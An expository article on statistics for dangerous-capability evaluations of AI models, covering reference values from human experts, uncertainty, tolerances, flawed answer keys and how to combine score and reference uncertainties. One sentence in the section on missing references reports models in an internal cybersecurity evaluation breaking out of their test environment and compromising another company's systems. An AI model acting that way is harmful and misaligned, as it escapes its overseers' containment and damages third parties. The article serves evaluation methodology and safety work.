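# Statistical acceptance criteria for dangerous-capability evaluations with uncertain reference values

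## What does it mean for a model's score to agree with a reference?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers and government institutes run these tests mainly on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model's ability to do AI research by itself. In the simplest form, the model answers a fixed set of questions, for instance about why a virology experiment failed, and the evaluator counts the correct answers. In a more elaborate form, novices try a laboratory task, some with the model's help and some with only the internet, and the evaluator compares the groups' success rates. Evaluators call the difference *uplift*.

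A dangerous-capability evaluation usually produces one number, which means little on its own. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that a score of 60% gives no clear idea of real-world risk. The questions might be so easy that most students would score 60%, or so hard that a professor would score only 30%. Interpreting the score requires a second number to compare it with, called the *reference value*. This can be the average score of a group of human experts, the score of an earlier model, or a directly measured outcome, such as the share of novices who complete a laboratory procedure.

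The appropriate reference depends on the question being asked. For chemical and biological tests, McCaslin and colleagues expect human experts to be the most informative comparison in many cases. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which is concerned with general ability, proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions, response format and tools as the model. A model could easily outscore that group and still score below expert virologists. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introductory think-tank article, considers how much risk a model adds to the tools an actor already has, so the natural reference for uplift is what the same kind of person achieves without the model.

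### What hangs on the comparison

Several large developers have published safety frameworks that name capabilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards. A typical one is the ability to help people with basic technical training build a biological weapon. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of practice among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how test results feed into these frameworks. If a model scores consistently below an older model that its developer already judged safe to release, the developer can usually stop there. Otherwise, the developer tests for specific skills that experts regard as bottlenecks, often using human expert performance as the threshold. If a novice with the model still does much worse than an expert, the bottleneck probably remains. If the model overcomes every bottleneck, the developer either adds precautionary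 safeguards or runs a costly simulation of a whole attack.

The comparison helps determine whether a model is released, with what safeguards, and after how much more testing. A mistaken result could lead the developer to clear a model that has the capability, or to impose unnecessary safeguards or testing on one that lacks it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers may lean towards sending too many models on for further assessment, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running another test. That preference is sensible, but turning it into a rule requires specifying how large a difference matters and how sure the evaluator has to be.

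### Forty-four against thirty-eight

In an invented example, a model answers 200 questions about laboratory troubleshooting and gets 88 right, a score of 44%. Twelve experts average 38%, with a standard deviation of 12 points between experts. Each expert answers a separate set of comparable questions. If the model's set was easy, that would not raise the experts' scores, so the error in the model's score is independent of the error in the experts' average.

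| | Model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | one model | 12 people |
| Questions | 200 | a separate comparable set for each expert |
| Result | 88 correct, 44% | average 38% |
| Spread between experts | – | standard deviation of 12 points |

The naive reading is that 44 beats 38, so the model is better than the experts.

That reading treats both numbers as exact, and neither is. The evaluator wants to know what share of all questions of this kind the model would get right, and another 200 questions would have given a somewhat different score. The experts' 38% also only estimates the average for everyone who might have counted as an expert. Individual experts' scores vary widely, with a standard deviation of 12 points, so another twelve experts would likely have produced a different average. If individual scores follow a bell curve, about a third of experts fall below 26% or above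 50%, so many experts would outscore this model.

### Error, uncertainty and tolerance

*Error* is the difference between a measured value and the true one. Evaluators don't know the exact error in a particular case, or they would subtract it, but they can estimate how large it is likely to be. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), whose members include the main international bodies for measurement and standards, publishes the rules that laboratories use to make this estimate. Its *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) describes uncertainty as the doubt about the true value "that remains after making a measurement".

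*Standard uncertainty* is that doubt expressed as a standard deviation. It is easy to confuse with the spread of the raw data. The 12 points in the example describe how much individual experts' scores differ from one another. The standard uncertainty of their average is smaller because high and low scores partly cancel out, and it shrinks as more experts take part. The relevant figure for the difference between the model and the experts is the *combined uncertainty*, which accounts for the errors of both.

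A *confidence interval* turns a standard uncertainty into a range. The method for calculating a 95% interval would produce a range containing the true value 95% of the time if the test were repeated many times. When errors follow a bell curve, the interval extends about two standard uncertainties to either side of the result. McCaslin and colleagues give sample passages of good reporting, in which an imaginary model scores 47.3%, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%, and 15 imaginary experts score 62%, with an interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. The experts' interval is about twice as wide. People are expensive to recruit and differ a great deal, so the reference can easily be less certain than the model's score.

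This kind of confidence interval covers only chance variation. It does not account for faults that bias all the answers in the same direction, such as a wrong answer key or weak *elicitation* (prompting, equipping or tuning a model so that a test shows its full ability). If the evaluator prompted the model badly, 44% may be too low, and adding more questions would not reveal by how much.

*Tolerance* is the largest difference between score and reference that the evaluator has decided in advance to accept. Industry has long used such limits. JCGM (2012), in guidance on checking items against requirements, gives the example of a grocery scale that must read between 999.5 and 1,000.5 grams with a standard one-kilogram weight on it. (JCGM uses "tolerance" for the full width between the two limits, one gram in this example. For evaluations, it is more convenient to use the word for the distance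 from the reference to one limit, half a gram.) The weight's own error is so small that an inspector can ignore it, but a reference value based on twelve experts has a much larger error.

UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance for the British laboratories it accredits, says that one can think of a specification as a requirement on the true value. A tolerance of five points is therefore a limit on the true gap between model and experts. The observed gap of six points in the example does not by itself show that the true gap is larger than five, nor would an observed gap of four have shown that it was smaller.

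The *acceptance criterion* is the complete rule, fixed before the test, that turns a score, a reference and their uncertainties into a verdict. For example, evaluators might clear the model if the whole 95% interval for the difference lies below plus five points, treat it as over the threshold if the whole interval lies above plus five, and otherwise collect more data. A threshold such as "below expert level" is not a complete criterion, because it doesn't specify how to handle the uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators to say whether they set their thresholds before or after running the test, because people who have seen the score can move the threshold. No statistical method can determine where the threshold should be. JCGM calls the choice of limits a business or policy decision, which depends on the consequences of getting it wrong.

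### Three claims that sound alike

People say that a model is "at expert level" or "comparable to its predecessor" and can mean quite different things by it.

Agreement could first mean that the model *matches* the reference, with a true difference no larger than the tolerance in either direction. Statisticians check this with an *equivalence test*. They start by assuming that the difference is larger than the tolerance, and conclude that the scores agree only if the data rule that out. A small evaluation with a wide confidence interval therefore can't pass, however close the two scores are.

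Agreement can also mean that the model's score *does not exceed the reference by more than the tolerance*. Safety arguments usually need this meaning, because a model that is much worse at virology than the experts is not a safety concern. Since only the upper limit matters, a model that scores far below the reference can pass even with fairly crude data.

Lastly, someone may mean that the model *exceeds* the reference, as in "44 beats 38". The data then have to rule out a true difference that is zero or negative. A stricter version requires the model to exceed the reference by more than the tolerance.

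The table applies a five-point tolerance to six invented intervals for the model's score minus the reference value. None of the intervals comes from the running example.

| Interval for the difference, in points | Matches within 5 | Exceeds by no more than 5 | Exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to +3 | shown | shown | open |
| −20 to −8 | ruled out | shown | ruled out |
| +1 to +4 | shown | shown | shown |
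| +2 to +9 | open | open | shown |
| +7 to +15 | ruled out | ruled out | shown |
| −9 to +11 | open | open | open |

The interval from +1 to +4 supports all three claims at once. The model is better than the reference, but by an amount too small to matter to the evaluator. A report could truthfully state either finding alone.

The intervals in the first and last rows both contain zero, so the usual significance test finds no significant difference in either. Yet the first is good evidence of close agreement, while the last is compatible with a model nine points worse than the reference or eleven points better. Someone who reads "no significant difference" as "the same" will draw the same reassuring conclusion from both, and will draw it more often from smaller studies. For example, CSIS describes a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect of help from mid-2025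 AI models on whether people completed a multi-stage biological task. Whether that result shows that the effect is small or merely fails to detect a large one depends on the width of the interval. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that statistical noise can hide a capability when simulated attacks give negative results.

### The fourth verdict

An evaluator who answers yes or no based on the interval from −9 to +11 claims more than the data support, so the right verdict is *inconclusive*. In measurement science, JCGM lists performing another measurement as a possible decision alongside accepting and rejecting, although its guidance develops only the choice between those two.

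A developer must still decide what to do when a test is inconclusive. Suppose one company adds safeguards only when a test shows that a model exceeds the experts, and another leaves them off only when a test shows that the model does not exceed the experts by more than five points. If the result is inconclusive, the first company releases the model without safeguards and the second does not. The policies differ in whether a company needs evidence to add safeguards or to leave them off, and with small tests this difference can matter more than the exact size of the tolerance. The first policy also gives companies an incentive to run tests too small to show anything, because they can then avoid ever having to add safeguards.

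A result can also be inconclusive because the test is easier than the real task, and more data will not fix that. In an example passage by McCaslin and colleagues, an evaluator registers in advance that a score below 60%, the average of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting ability. A score of 60% or more would be only some evidence for the ability and would call for further testing, because the test is multiple-choice and probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. Passing such a test is much weaker evidence than failing it, even if the test has ten thousand questions.

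The example rule is still flawed as an acceptance criterion because it ignores the uncertainty in both scores. Read literally, it clears a model that scores 59%, even though the undergraduates' 60% is an average from a sample and the model's score also has error. Elsewhere, the standard calls for uncertainties on both numbers.

### Held-out tests and missing references

Everything so far has assumed that a reference exists. For the tests that evaluators trust most, it often doesn't.

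A *held-out test* is one that appears in neither the model's training data nor the data evaluators use to calibrate the comparison. A model that saw the questions during training can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. If evaluators use a set of results to choose their tolerance, or to work out how scores translate into real outcomes, those same results will tend to agree with the rule they arrive at, so they need new results to test it.

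Keeping questions private helps with the first condition. The chemical and biological tests in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) include public question sets, private sets on dual-use skills, and private sets that correspond directly to work with harmful agents or use deliberate stand-ins for them. But privacy also makes it hard to measure how well people do on a test. A public benchmark may already have a human average from years ago. With a new private test, possibly nobody outside the team that wrote it has attempted the tasks, and each expert who does is one more person who has seen the questions.

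Cost and law can also make a human comparison difficult to obtain, and McCaslin and colleagues accept both as reasons for leaving one out. In one of their example explanations, export controls limit the test to people who meet the legal definition of US persons, and approval for each technical area takes six to twelve months. They also accept that a human comparison may be useless, for instance when weaker models already score far above the experts.

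Sometimes evaluators cannot obtain the *ground truth*, a direct measurement of the outcome that the evaluation stands in for. For example, no one can ethically check a question set on pathogens by seeing who can make a pathogen. Evaluators therefore use harmless substitutes, whose results may not carry over to the real outcome. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It notes that the study covered only writing the protocol, not producing anything. In cyber tests, realism can itself be dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had broken out of their test environment and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. CSIS concludes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce the settings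 they represent and, after such containment failures, should not try to.

A missing reference is a different problem from an uncertain one. In the running example, the experts' 38% is uncertain, but the uncertainty can be estimated from the number of experts (twelve) and the spread of their scores (12 points). Without the experts' scores, there would be no reference to compare with the model's 44%. McCaslin and colleagues allow evaluators to substitute a panel of specialists' judgement of what score would be worrying. However closely the panel members agree, their answer is a judgement about where the threshold should be, not a measurement of what people score on the test.

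## Where do reference values come from, and how wrong can they be?

In the running example, we can work out how far chance may have moved the experts' average, but real reference values seldom come with enough information to do this. Evaluators take them from human experts' scores, the time people need to finish a task, an answer key, a physical measurement or another model's score. Chance affects all of these, but each kind also has its own biases, such as hurried experts or mistakes in the key, which collecting more data does not remove.

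### How virologists came to score 22%

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), published in 2025, measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, describes how it built the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions double-blind, and SecureBio removed those that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322.

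To get a human reference, SecureBio gave each expert virologist a subset of the questions matched to their self-reported expertise. The experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the leading model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test.

Specialists averaged only 22% on questions about their own subject, probably in part because of the question format. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), who later gave the VCT and similar tests to novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, write that the experts had to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten. With seven statements, an expert who judges each one correctly 80% of the time gets the whole question right only 21% of the time, if the mistakes are independent. Virologists could therefore average 22% while judging most individual statements correctly.

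Zhang and colleagues report that the experts had not seen the questions before, had 15 to 30 minutes for each, and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The ban on colleagues is a real restriction. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's article recalls that troubleshooting during a PhD often meant showing several colleagues pictures of cells or gels and asking for advice. The 22% is therefore a reference for a virologist working alone for at most half an hour per question, and a laboratory group might well do better.

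The answer to each VCT question is the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than expected at identifying that consensus, but some of the gap could come from errors in the answer key. SecureBio reports a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers, and it considers how reliable expert knowledge is as a yardstick to be an open problem.

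SecureBio's short summary article doesn't report how many experts took the test (the 68 virologists wrote the questions), what they were paid, or how much their scores varied. The models' percentile ranks allow a rough guess at the variation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%, 11.5 points above the expert average, and ranked at the 75th percentile of the virologists. If the experts' scores follow a bell curve, the 75th percentile is about two-thirds of a standard deviation above the mean, so one standard deviation would be about 17 points. The same calculation for o3, which outperformed 94% of the virologists, gives 14 points.

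This estimate is crude, because the ranks come from each expert's own questions while the scores come from the whole test, and because scores that average 22% can't follow a true bell curve when they can't fall below zero. Still, with a standard deviation of about 16 points, the average would have a standard uncertainty of 5 points with ten experts and 2.5 with forty. The difference hardly matters for o3, which leads by more than 20 points. But a model that scores 28% leads by only 6 points, which could be noise with ten experts but probably not with forty.

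### Who counts as an expert

McCaslin and colleagues, drawing heavily on guidance about human baselines by K. L. Wei and colleagues (2025), recommend that evaluators report the number of people tested to set a reference value, their specific fields, and their education or experience. Evaluators should also report how they recruited participants, including anything likely to bias the sample, such as recruiting everyone from one research group. Ideally, they should choose the number of participants in advance using a power calculation, which estimates how many people are needed to detect a difference of a given size. The report should also disclose any difference between the human test and the model's test. Evaluators sometimes shorten the human version to save money or, as SecureBio did, grade people only on questions in their own field.

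Much of the guidance concerns effort. McCaslin and colleagues point out that people, like models, need the right conditions to show what they can do, including enough time, the right tools and a reason to try. In their hypothetical example of good practice, evaluators pay experts $200 an hour, with a bonus of up to another $200 for a high score, and report how long people spent on a typical question. Poorly motivated experts produce a reference value that is too low, and a model that beats it will look more dangerous than it is.

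Measuring a human reference value involves many choices. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biology tasks for AI agents, recruited biologists with a relevant PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least one year of molecular biology or cloning, and at least two years of Python programming. Participants had up to five hours per task and received a flat $200 for each task finished, which may reward haste because working faster raises their hourly pay. The developers told participants not to use AI, took screenshots through the hiring platform, and compared the submissions with AI-generated answers.

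Such checks guard against the opposite error. If experts use a model without disclosing it, their average rises and the model under test looks less capable by comparison. This is getting harder to avoid because ordinary search engines now include AI answers. Zhang and colleagues had to tell their internet-only participants to search in a mode that leaves out Google's AI summaries, and they concede that some participants might have used models elsewhere.

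Even when participants try their hardest and no one cheats, the reference value depends heavily on who is tested. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with only internet access scored 5.1% on the VCT, while experts scored 22.2%. The expert figure is presumably SecureBio's measurement again, since several of them work there, so it doesn't independently confirm that measurement. A model that scored 15% would score about three times as high as the novices but well below the experts. The novice figure is also uncertain because only ten people, all from non-scientific backgrounds, took the written and multiple-choice tests. They each answered many questions, but ten people are a small sample of the novices who might misuse a model.

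The way the evaluator summarises the experts' results matters almost as much. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results for 19 PhD scientists on 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols. The median expert scored 42%, while the "consensus" expert baseline was 54%. All the models OpenAI tested fell below both figures, so the choice of baseline made no difference, but a model scoring 48% would have been above expert level by the median and below it by the consensus baseline.

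*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design and interpret experiments, uses a stricter reference, the best of at least two human attempts at each task. That reference depends on how many people tried. If the evaluator in the running example replaced the experts' average of 38% with the better of two randomly chosen experts, the reference would be about 45% on average, assuming a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 points. The best of three would be about 48%, and the best of all twelve about 58%. The model's 44% is above the experts' average but below all three of these references.

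A reference value set by the best human attempt can only rise as attempts are added, so more data does not settle it. This is tolerable when the claim is that a model *exceeds* human ability, since a higher bar makes the claim harder to establish. It is risky when the claim is that a model stays *below* expert level, because an evaluator could make the model look safer by recruiting more people.

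A reference value applies only to the set of questions it came from. The same model card uses 350 held-out virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, on which the average human baseline is 40%. The VCT also contains virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, but using its reference value of 22% for the held-out set would be 18 percentage points too low.

### Completion times

An evaluator can measure how long tasks take people, rather than how many they get right, and describe a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. These times vary with people's skill and their familiarity with the particular task, and a few very slow people can raise the average a lot.

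The most harmful error comes from leaving out people who don't finish. Suppose five experts attempt a task with a five-hour limit. Three finish, in two, three and four hours, and two run out of time. An evaluator who averages only the finishers reports three hours. But the median of all five is four hours, and the average is more than 3.8 hours, because the last two needed more than five hours each. Recruiting fifty experts under the same limit would reduce the random error but not this bias. The reference value is too short, so a model that completes the task looks less capable than it is. If nobody has timed the task, evaluators may use an estimated time, which has no measured spread.

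### When the answer key is wrong

Every human or machine score discussed so far depends on someone's decision about which answers are right. Two audits in 2026 showed how often those decisions are wrong, even in two tests whose makers had put unusual effort into checking them. Neither test is about weapons.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem. Epoch AI then reviewed a random subsample again and found errors in about 1 problem in 20, a rate it compared to that of other major benchmarks. In May 2026, Epoch AI said in a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath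 Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

The jump from 5% to 42% is too large to blame on the luck of the subsample. A second review finds only the errors that the second reviewer notices, so the rate it reports is a floor. If the true rate was 42% all along, the human re-reviewers noticed roughly one error in eight. (The problem set may have changed in the meantime, so the fraction is only indicative.)

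SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real faults in open-source software, and its answer key is a set of automated tests that the repaired program must pass. It is more directly relevant to dangerous capabilities than FrontierMath because OpenAI's framework for severe risks tracks progress in autonomous software engineering. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems, then keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of the 500, with at least six engineers examining each problem. The review found serious flaws in the tests or problem description for 59.4% of the 138.

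Most of the flawed tests were too narrow. One requires a function name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Others were too broad. For example, one problem description covers a single bug, but the tests also check fixes for two other bugs addressed in the same original update.

The 59.4% flaw rate applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, and flawed problems are naturally more common in such a group. About 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, are known to be flawed. The other 362 may also have faults, such as tests that accept a wrong repair, but auditing problems that a model keeps failing is a poor way to find faults of that kind.

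Wrong answer keys lower the highest score that honest work can earn. If 82 of the 500 problems are impossible to pass honestly, a perfect engineer gets 418 right, or 83.6%. The best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, which is 19 points below 100% but less than three points below that maximum. If an evaluator had set a danger threshold at 85%, only a model with inside knowledge could have reached it.

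Some models had that knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning referred to details missing from the problem description. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks, which is evidence that it had seen those tasks in training. Bad tests therefore lowered scores on this set of problems, and leaked answers raised them. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and has since audited it too.

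It is tempting to think that a wrong key does no harm to a *comparison*, since it hits model and experts alike. A little algebra shows why it does. Let *w* be the share of questions with a wrong key, *p* the share that someone truly answers correctly, and *q* the chance that this person gives the same wrong answer as the key. The observed score is then

(1 − *w*) × *p* + *w* × *q*.

Suppose that 10% of the keys in the running example are wrong and that those questions are no harder than the rest. If neither the model nor the experts ever reproduce a wrong answer in the key, *q* is zero, and the model's observed 44% and the experts' 38% correspond to true abilities of 48.9% and 42.2%. The true gap is then 6.7 points instead of 6. But experts often share the training of the people who wrote the key, and so may share their misconceptions. If the experts reproduce half of the key's errors and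 the model reproduces none, the experts' true ability is only 36.7%, and the true gap is 12 points, double the observed one. If the model has memorised the key, the observed gap is instead larger than the true one.

Adding a thousand questions with the same rate of wrong keys would not fix any of this. Only better review helps, and after a correction the evaluator has to rescore both the experts and the model. Corrections may affect model rankings less than absolute scores. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, an aggregator's summary of Epoch's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. Stable rankings would be little help to someone comparing a model with a fixed threshold.

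Lean, a programming language with no equivalent in virology, lets a computer verify each step of a mathematical proof, so no one needs an answer key. Epoch AI relies on this method for a newer collection of 68 unsolved problems, and notes that it works only if the problem has been translated into Lean correctly. AI translated 18 of the 68, and Epoch warns that errors may remain.

### What a certified reference looks like

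Chemists faced a similar problem long ago. A laboratory that measures lead in fish needs samples with a known lead content to find out whether its method reads high or low. It can buy a *certified reference material*, such as a jar of processed fish tissue with a certificate. The certificate states the lead content, the uncertainty of that value, and its *traceability*, a documented chain of comparisons that links the value to a recognised standard. The weight that an inspector uses to check a grocery scale can be traceable in the same way. Someone compared it with a more accurate weight, which had been compared with an even more accurate one, and each step has a recorded uncertainty.

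Producers of these materials, often national measurement institutes, also check that the material is the same from unit to unit and that it is stable. To check uniformity, they typically take 10 to 30 units from a batch and measure two or three samples from each. To check stability, they store units and measure them again over time, or speed up the ageing with heat.

AI evaluations usually report a reference value but often omit its uncertainty. *ABC-Bench* shows each model's score with a 95% interval, but the experts' average only as a dashed line. SecureBio's article gives its reference value, 22.1%, without an interval. Epoch did try to quantify the uncertainty of an answer key, but its estimate of "1 in 20" proved far too low.

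Uniformity is mostly an assumption. The running example supposes that each expert received a "comparable" set of questions, but real evaluators would have to show that. The VCT deliberately gave each expert a different subset. Stability is also doubtful. A public test becomes less reliable as its answers enter training data, and an expert average from before AI assistants became common may not describe experts who have worked with them for years.

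None of the human references described here has a documented chain of comparisons, but evaluators could build a short one by having every new panel of experts answer a common set of private questions along with the new test. If a panel scored 30% on the common questions where earlier panels had scored 38%, the evaluator would know that it was weaker or less motivated and could allow for that. The chain still would not lead back to a quantity that is independent of who is recruited, such as the amount of lead in a kilogram of fish, because "expert level" has no value until someone decides who the experts are.

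Dangerous-capability evaluations can use physical measurements directly, as when a laboratory trial checks whether a novice's cell culture grew. The trial's instruments can be fully traceable, but people still have to choose what counts as a successful attempt.

| Reference | Main error | Does more data shrink it? | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' average score | Who took part, and how hard they tried | Only the part due to chance | Too low if experts are rushed or poorly paid; too high if they secretly use AI |
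| Best human attempt | Depends on the number of attempts | No, it keeps rising | Upwards with every attempt |
| Human completion time | Unfinished attempts left out | No, unless the time limit is also longer | Too short |
| Answer key or automated tests | Wrong answers, or tests that reject correct work | No, only better review does | Scores too low, except for those who share the key's errors or have seen it |
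| Certified physical measurement | Calibration of the instrument | Repeats shrink the scatter, not the calibration error | Either way, usually within the stated uncertainty |
| Another model's score | Weak elicitation of that model | Only the part due to chance | Too low |

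## How are the uncertainty of the score and that of the reference combined?

In the running example, the model scores 44% and the twelve experts average 38%. To find out how much of the six-point gap could be due to chance, an evaluator needs the standard uncertainty of each number and a rule for combining them.

Evaluators usually calculate the standard error of the model's score as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. A score of 44% on 200 questions gives a standard error of 3.5 points. For the experts' average, the evaluator divides the standard deviation between experts by the square root of their number. With a standard deviation of 12 points and 12 experts, the result is also 3.5 points.

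### Subtracting one uncertain number from another

If the model's score is off by *a* and the experts' average by *b*, the difference is off by *a* − *b*. The square of that error is *a*² + *b*² − 2*ab*. Over many imagined repetitions of the whole evaluation, *a*² and *b*² average out to the squares of the two standard uncertainties. The average of *ab* is the *covariance*, which measures how far the two errors move together. The combined uncertainty is therefore

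u = √(u_model² + u_ref² − 2 × covariance).

JCGM (2008), the main volume of the guide to measurement uncertainty, gives a general version of the formula for any calculation with any number of inputs, and mentions subtraction as a simple case. The guide covers quantities but not class labels, as Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) point out in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*. A share of correct answers is a quantity, so the formula applies to it, but no one can attach a plus-or-minus to the label "expert level".

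Each expert in the running example has a separate set of questions, so the two errors are independent and their covariance is zero. The combined uncertainty is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or 4.9 points. This is less than the sum of the two uncertainties, 7 points, because the errors are rarely both large and in opposite directions. A 95% interval for the gap is six points plus or minus 1.96 times the combined uncertainty.

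| How the evaluator treats the experts' 38% | Standard uncertainty of the difference | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3.5 points | −0.9 to 12.9 |
| Uncertain | 4.9 points | −3.7 to 15.7 |
| Uncertain, with a correction for having only twelve experts | 4.9 points | −3.9 to 15.9 |

The correction in the last row is needed because the 12-point standard deviation comes from the same twelve people as the average. A standard deviation estimated from twelve observations is uncertain by about 21%, by an approximation in JCGM's guide. The *t-distribution* allows for this by replacing 1.96 with a larger multiplier, which is 2.20 for the experts' average alone. The multiplier for the difference is only about 2.02, because half of the variance comes from the model's 200 questions. With four experts, that multiplier would be about 2.5.

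The same formula works on published intervals. Sample passages by McCaslin and colleagues give an imaginary model's score as 47.3% (42.1% to 52.5%) and the experts' as 62% (51.7% to 72.3%). If the errors are independent, the half-widths of 5.2 and 10.3 points combine to √(5.2² + 10.3²), or 11.5. The model is 14.7 points behind, so the interval for the difference runs from −26.2 to −3.2. That interval excludes zero even though the two published intervals overlap slightly, so checking for overlap is a poor substitute for calculating the interval of the difference.

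Many reference values come without an interval. JCGM expects anyone using such a value to estimate its uncertainty from what they know about the quantity and the reliability of the source. SecureBio gives no interval for its 22.1% for virologists. If only ten virologists took part, the standard uncertainty of that value is roughly 5 points, based on the models' percentile ranks. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on 322 questions, with a standard uncertainty of 2.8 points. The combined uncertainty is then 5.7 points, and o3's lead of 21.7 points has an interval from about 10 to 33.

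### What the model's 3.5 points covers

A model's score can vary with the evaluator's choice of questions and, on the same questions, from one run to the next. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that standard accuracy metrics cannot distinguish a model that always fails the same tasks from one that fails different tasks each time if their average scores are the same.

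In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a statistical treatment of this problem, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3). It distinguishes two things that an accuracy figure might measure. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well the model does on exactly the questions in the test. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all potential questions similar to those.

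Suppose the evaluator asks the model each of *n* questions *k* times. Let *B* be the variance between questions in the model's chance of answering correctly, and *W* the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. The standard uncertainty is √(*W*/(*nk*)) for benchmark accuracy, which treats the questions as fixed, and √((*B* + *W*/*k*)/*n*) for generalized accuracy. Repeated runs shrink only the *W*/*k* term, so once that term is small compared with *B*, only new questions can reduce the uncertainty of generalized accuracy much further.

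Applied to the running example, and supposing that 70% of the variance lies between questions, the formulas give:

| | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |
| Generalized accuracy | 3.5 points | 3.0 points |

A comparison with experts should usually use generalized accuracy, because evaluators care whether a model can troubleshoot virology experiments, and the 200 questions matter only as a sample of such problems. In the running example it is the only option, because the experts answered other questions. The usual formula's 3.5 points is therefore the right uncertainty for the model's score. Ten runs would reduce it to 3.0 points, but the combined uncertainty would fall only from 4.9 to 4.6, because extra runs of the model don't reduce the uncertainty of the experts' score.

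Benchmark accuracy is enough for a narrower claim, such as that the model beats experts on these 200 questions. Even then, the evaluator has to include the uncertainty from the choice of experts. Reporting the model's score with the 0.6-point figure and drawing conclusions about virology in general would make the result look about five times as precise as it is.

Keller and colleagues tested their approach on 22 frontier models and three public benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite). None of these benchmarks tests dangerous capabilities, though GPQA-Diamond includes biology and chemistry. Besides simple averages, the team used *generalized linear mixed models*, a kind of regression that can estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. This regression treats the questions as random draws from a larger population.

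According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, the methods gave similar accuracy estimates on GPQA-Diamond but different intervals. For generalized accuracy, the simple average gave valid but wide intervals, repeated runs narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average gave intervals that were much too wide. Some pairs of AI models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The mixed model is more precise because it makes additional assumptions about the questions, and evaluators can only partly check those assumptions.

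The regression also separates the variance between questions from the variance between runs. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. NIST found that models answered each question more consistently on the table task than on the logic task, but varied more from question to question. A new set of table questions could therefore shift the average more than an equally large set of new logic questions, while repeated runs would reduce uncertainty more on the logic task.

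The usual formula can also greatly understate the uncertainty. If a test contains several versions of the same question, the answers are not independent, and 200 items may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent ones. The prompt wording and the choice of AI grader add further variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If the model's standard error of 3.5 points were 50% too small, the correct figure would be 7, and the interval for the difference would run from about −9 to 21.

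Few published comparisons account for the sampling of people, questions and runs together. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark that compares how people and language models reason, does so with 37 questions and five human participants. It puts GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance. The 95% interval extends from the 93rd to the 100th percentile when it accounts only for the small number of people, but starts at the 86th when it also includes questions and runs. For another model, the best estimate is the 53rd percentile and the interval extends from 0 to 91, so that model could be among the worst or well above average. People and questions contribute about equally to the uncertainty, and runs contribute less.

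These intervals come from *bootstrapping*, in which a computer repeatedly draws random samples from the people, questions and runs in the data and recalculates the result each time. The method is useful for quantities such as percentiles, where the subtraction formula does not work.

### When the model and the experts answer the same questions

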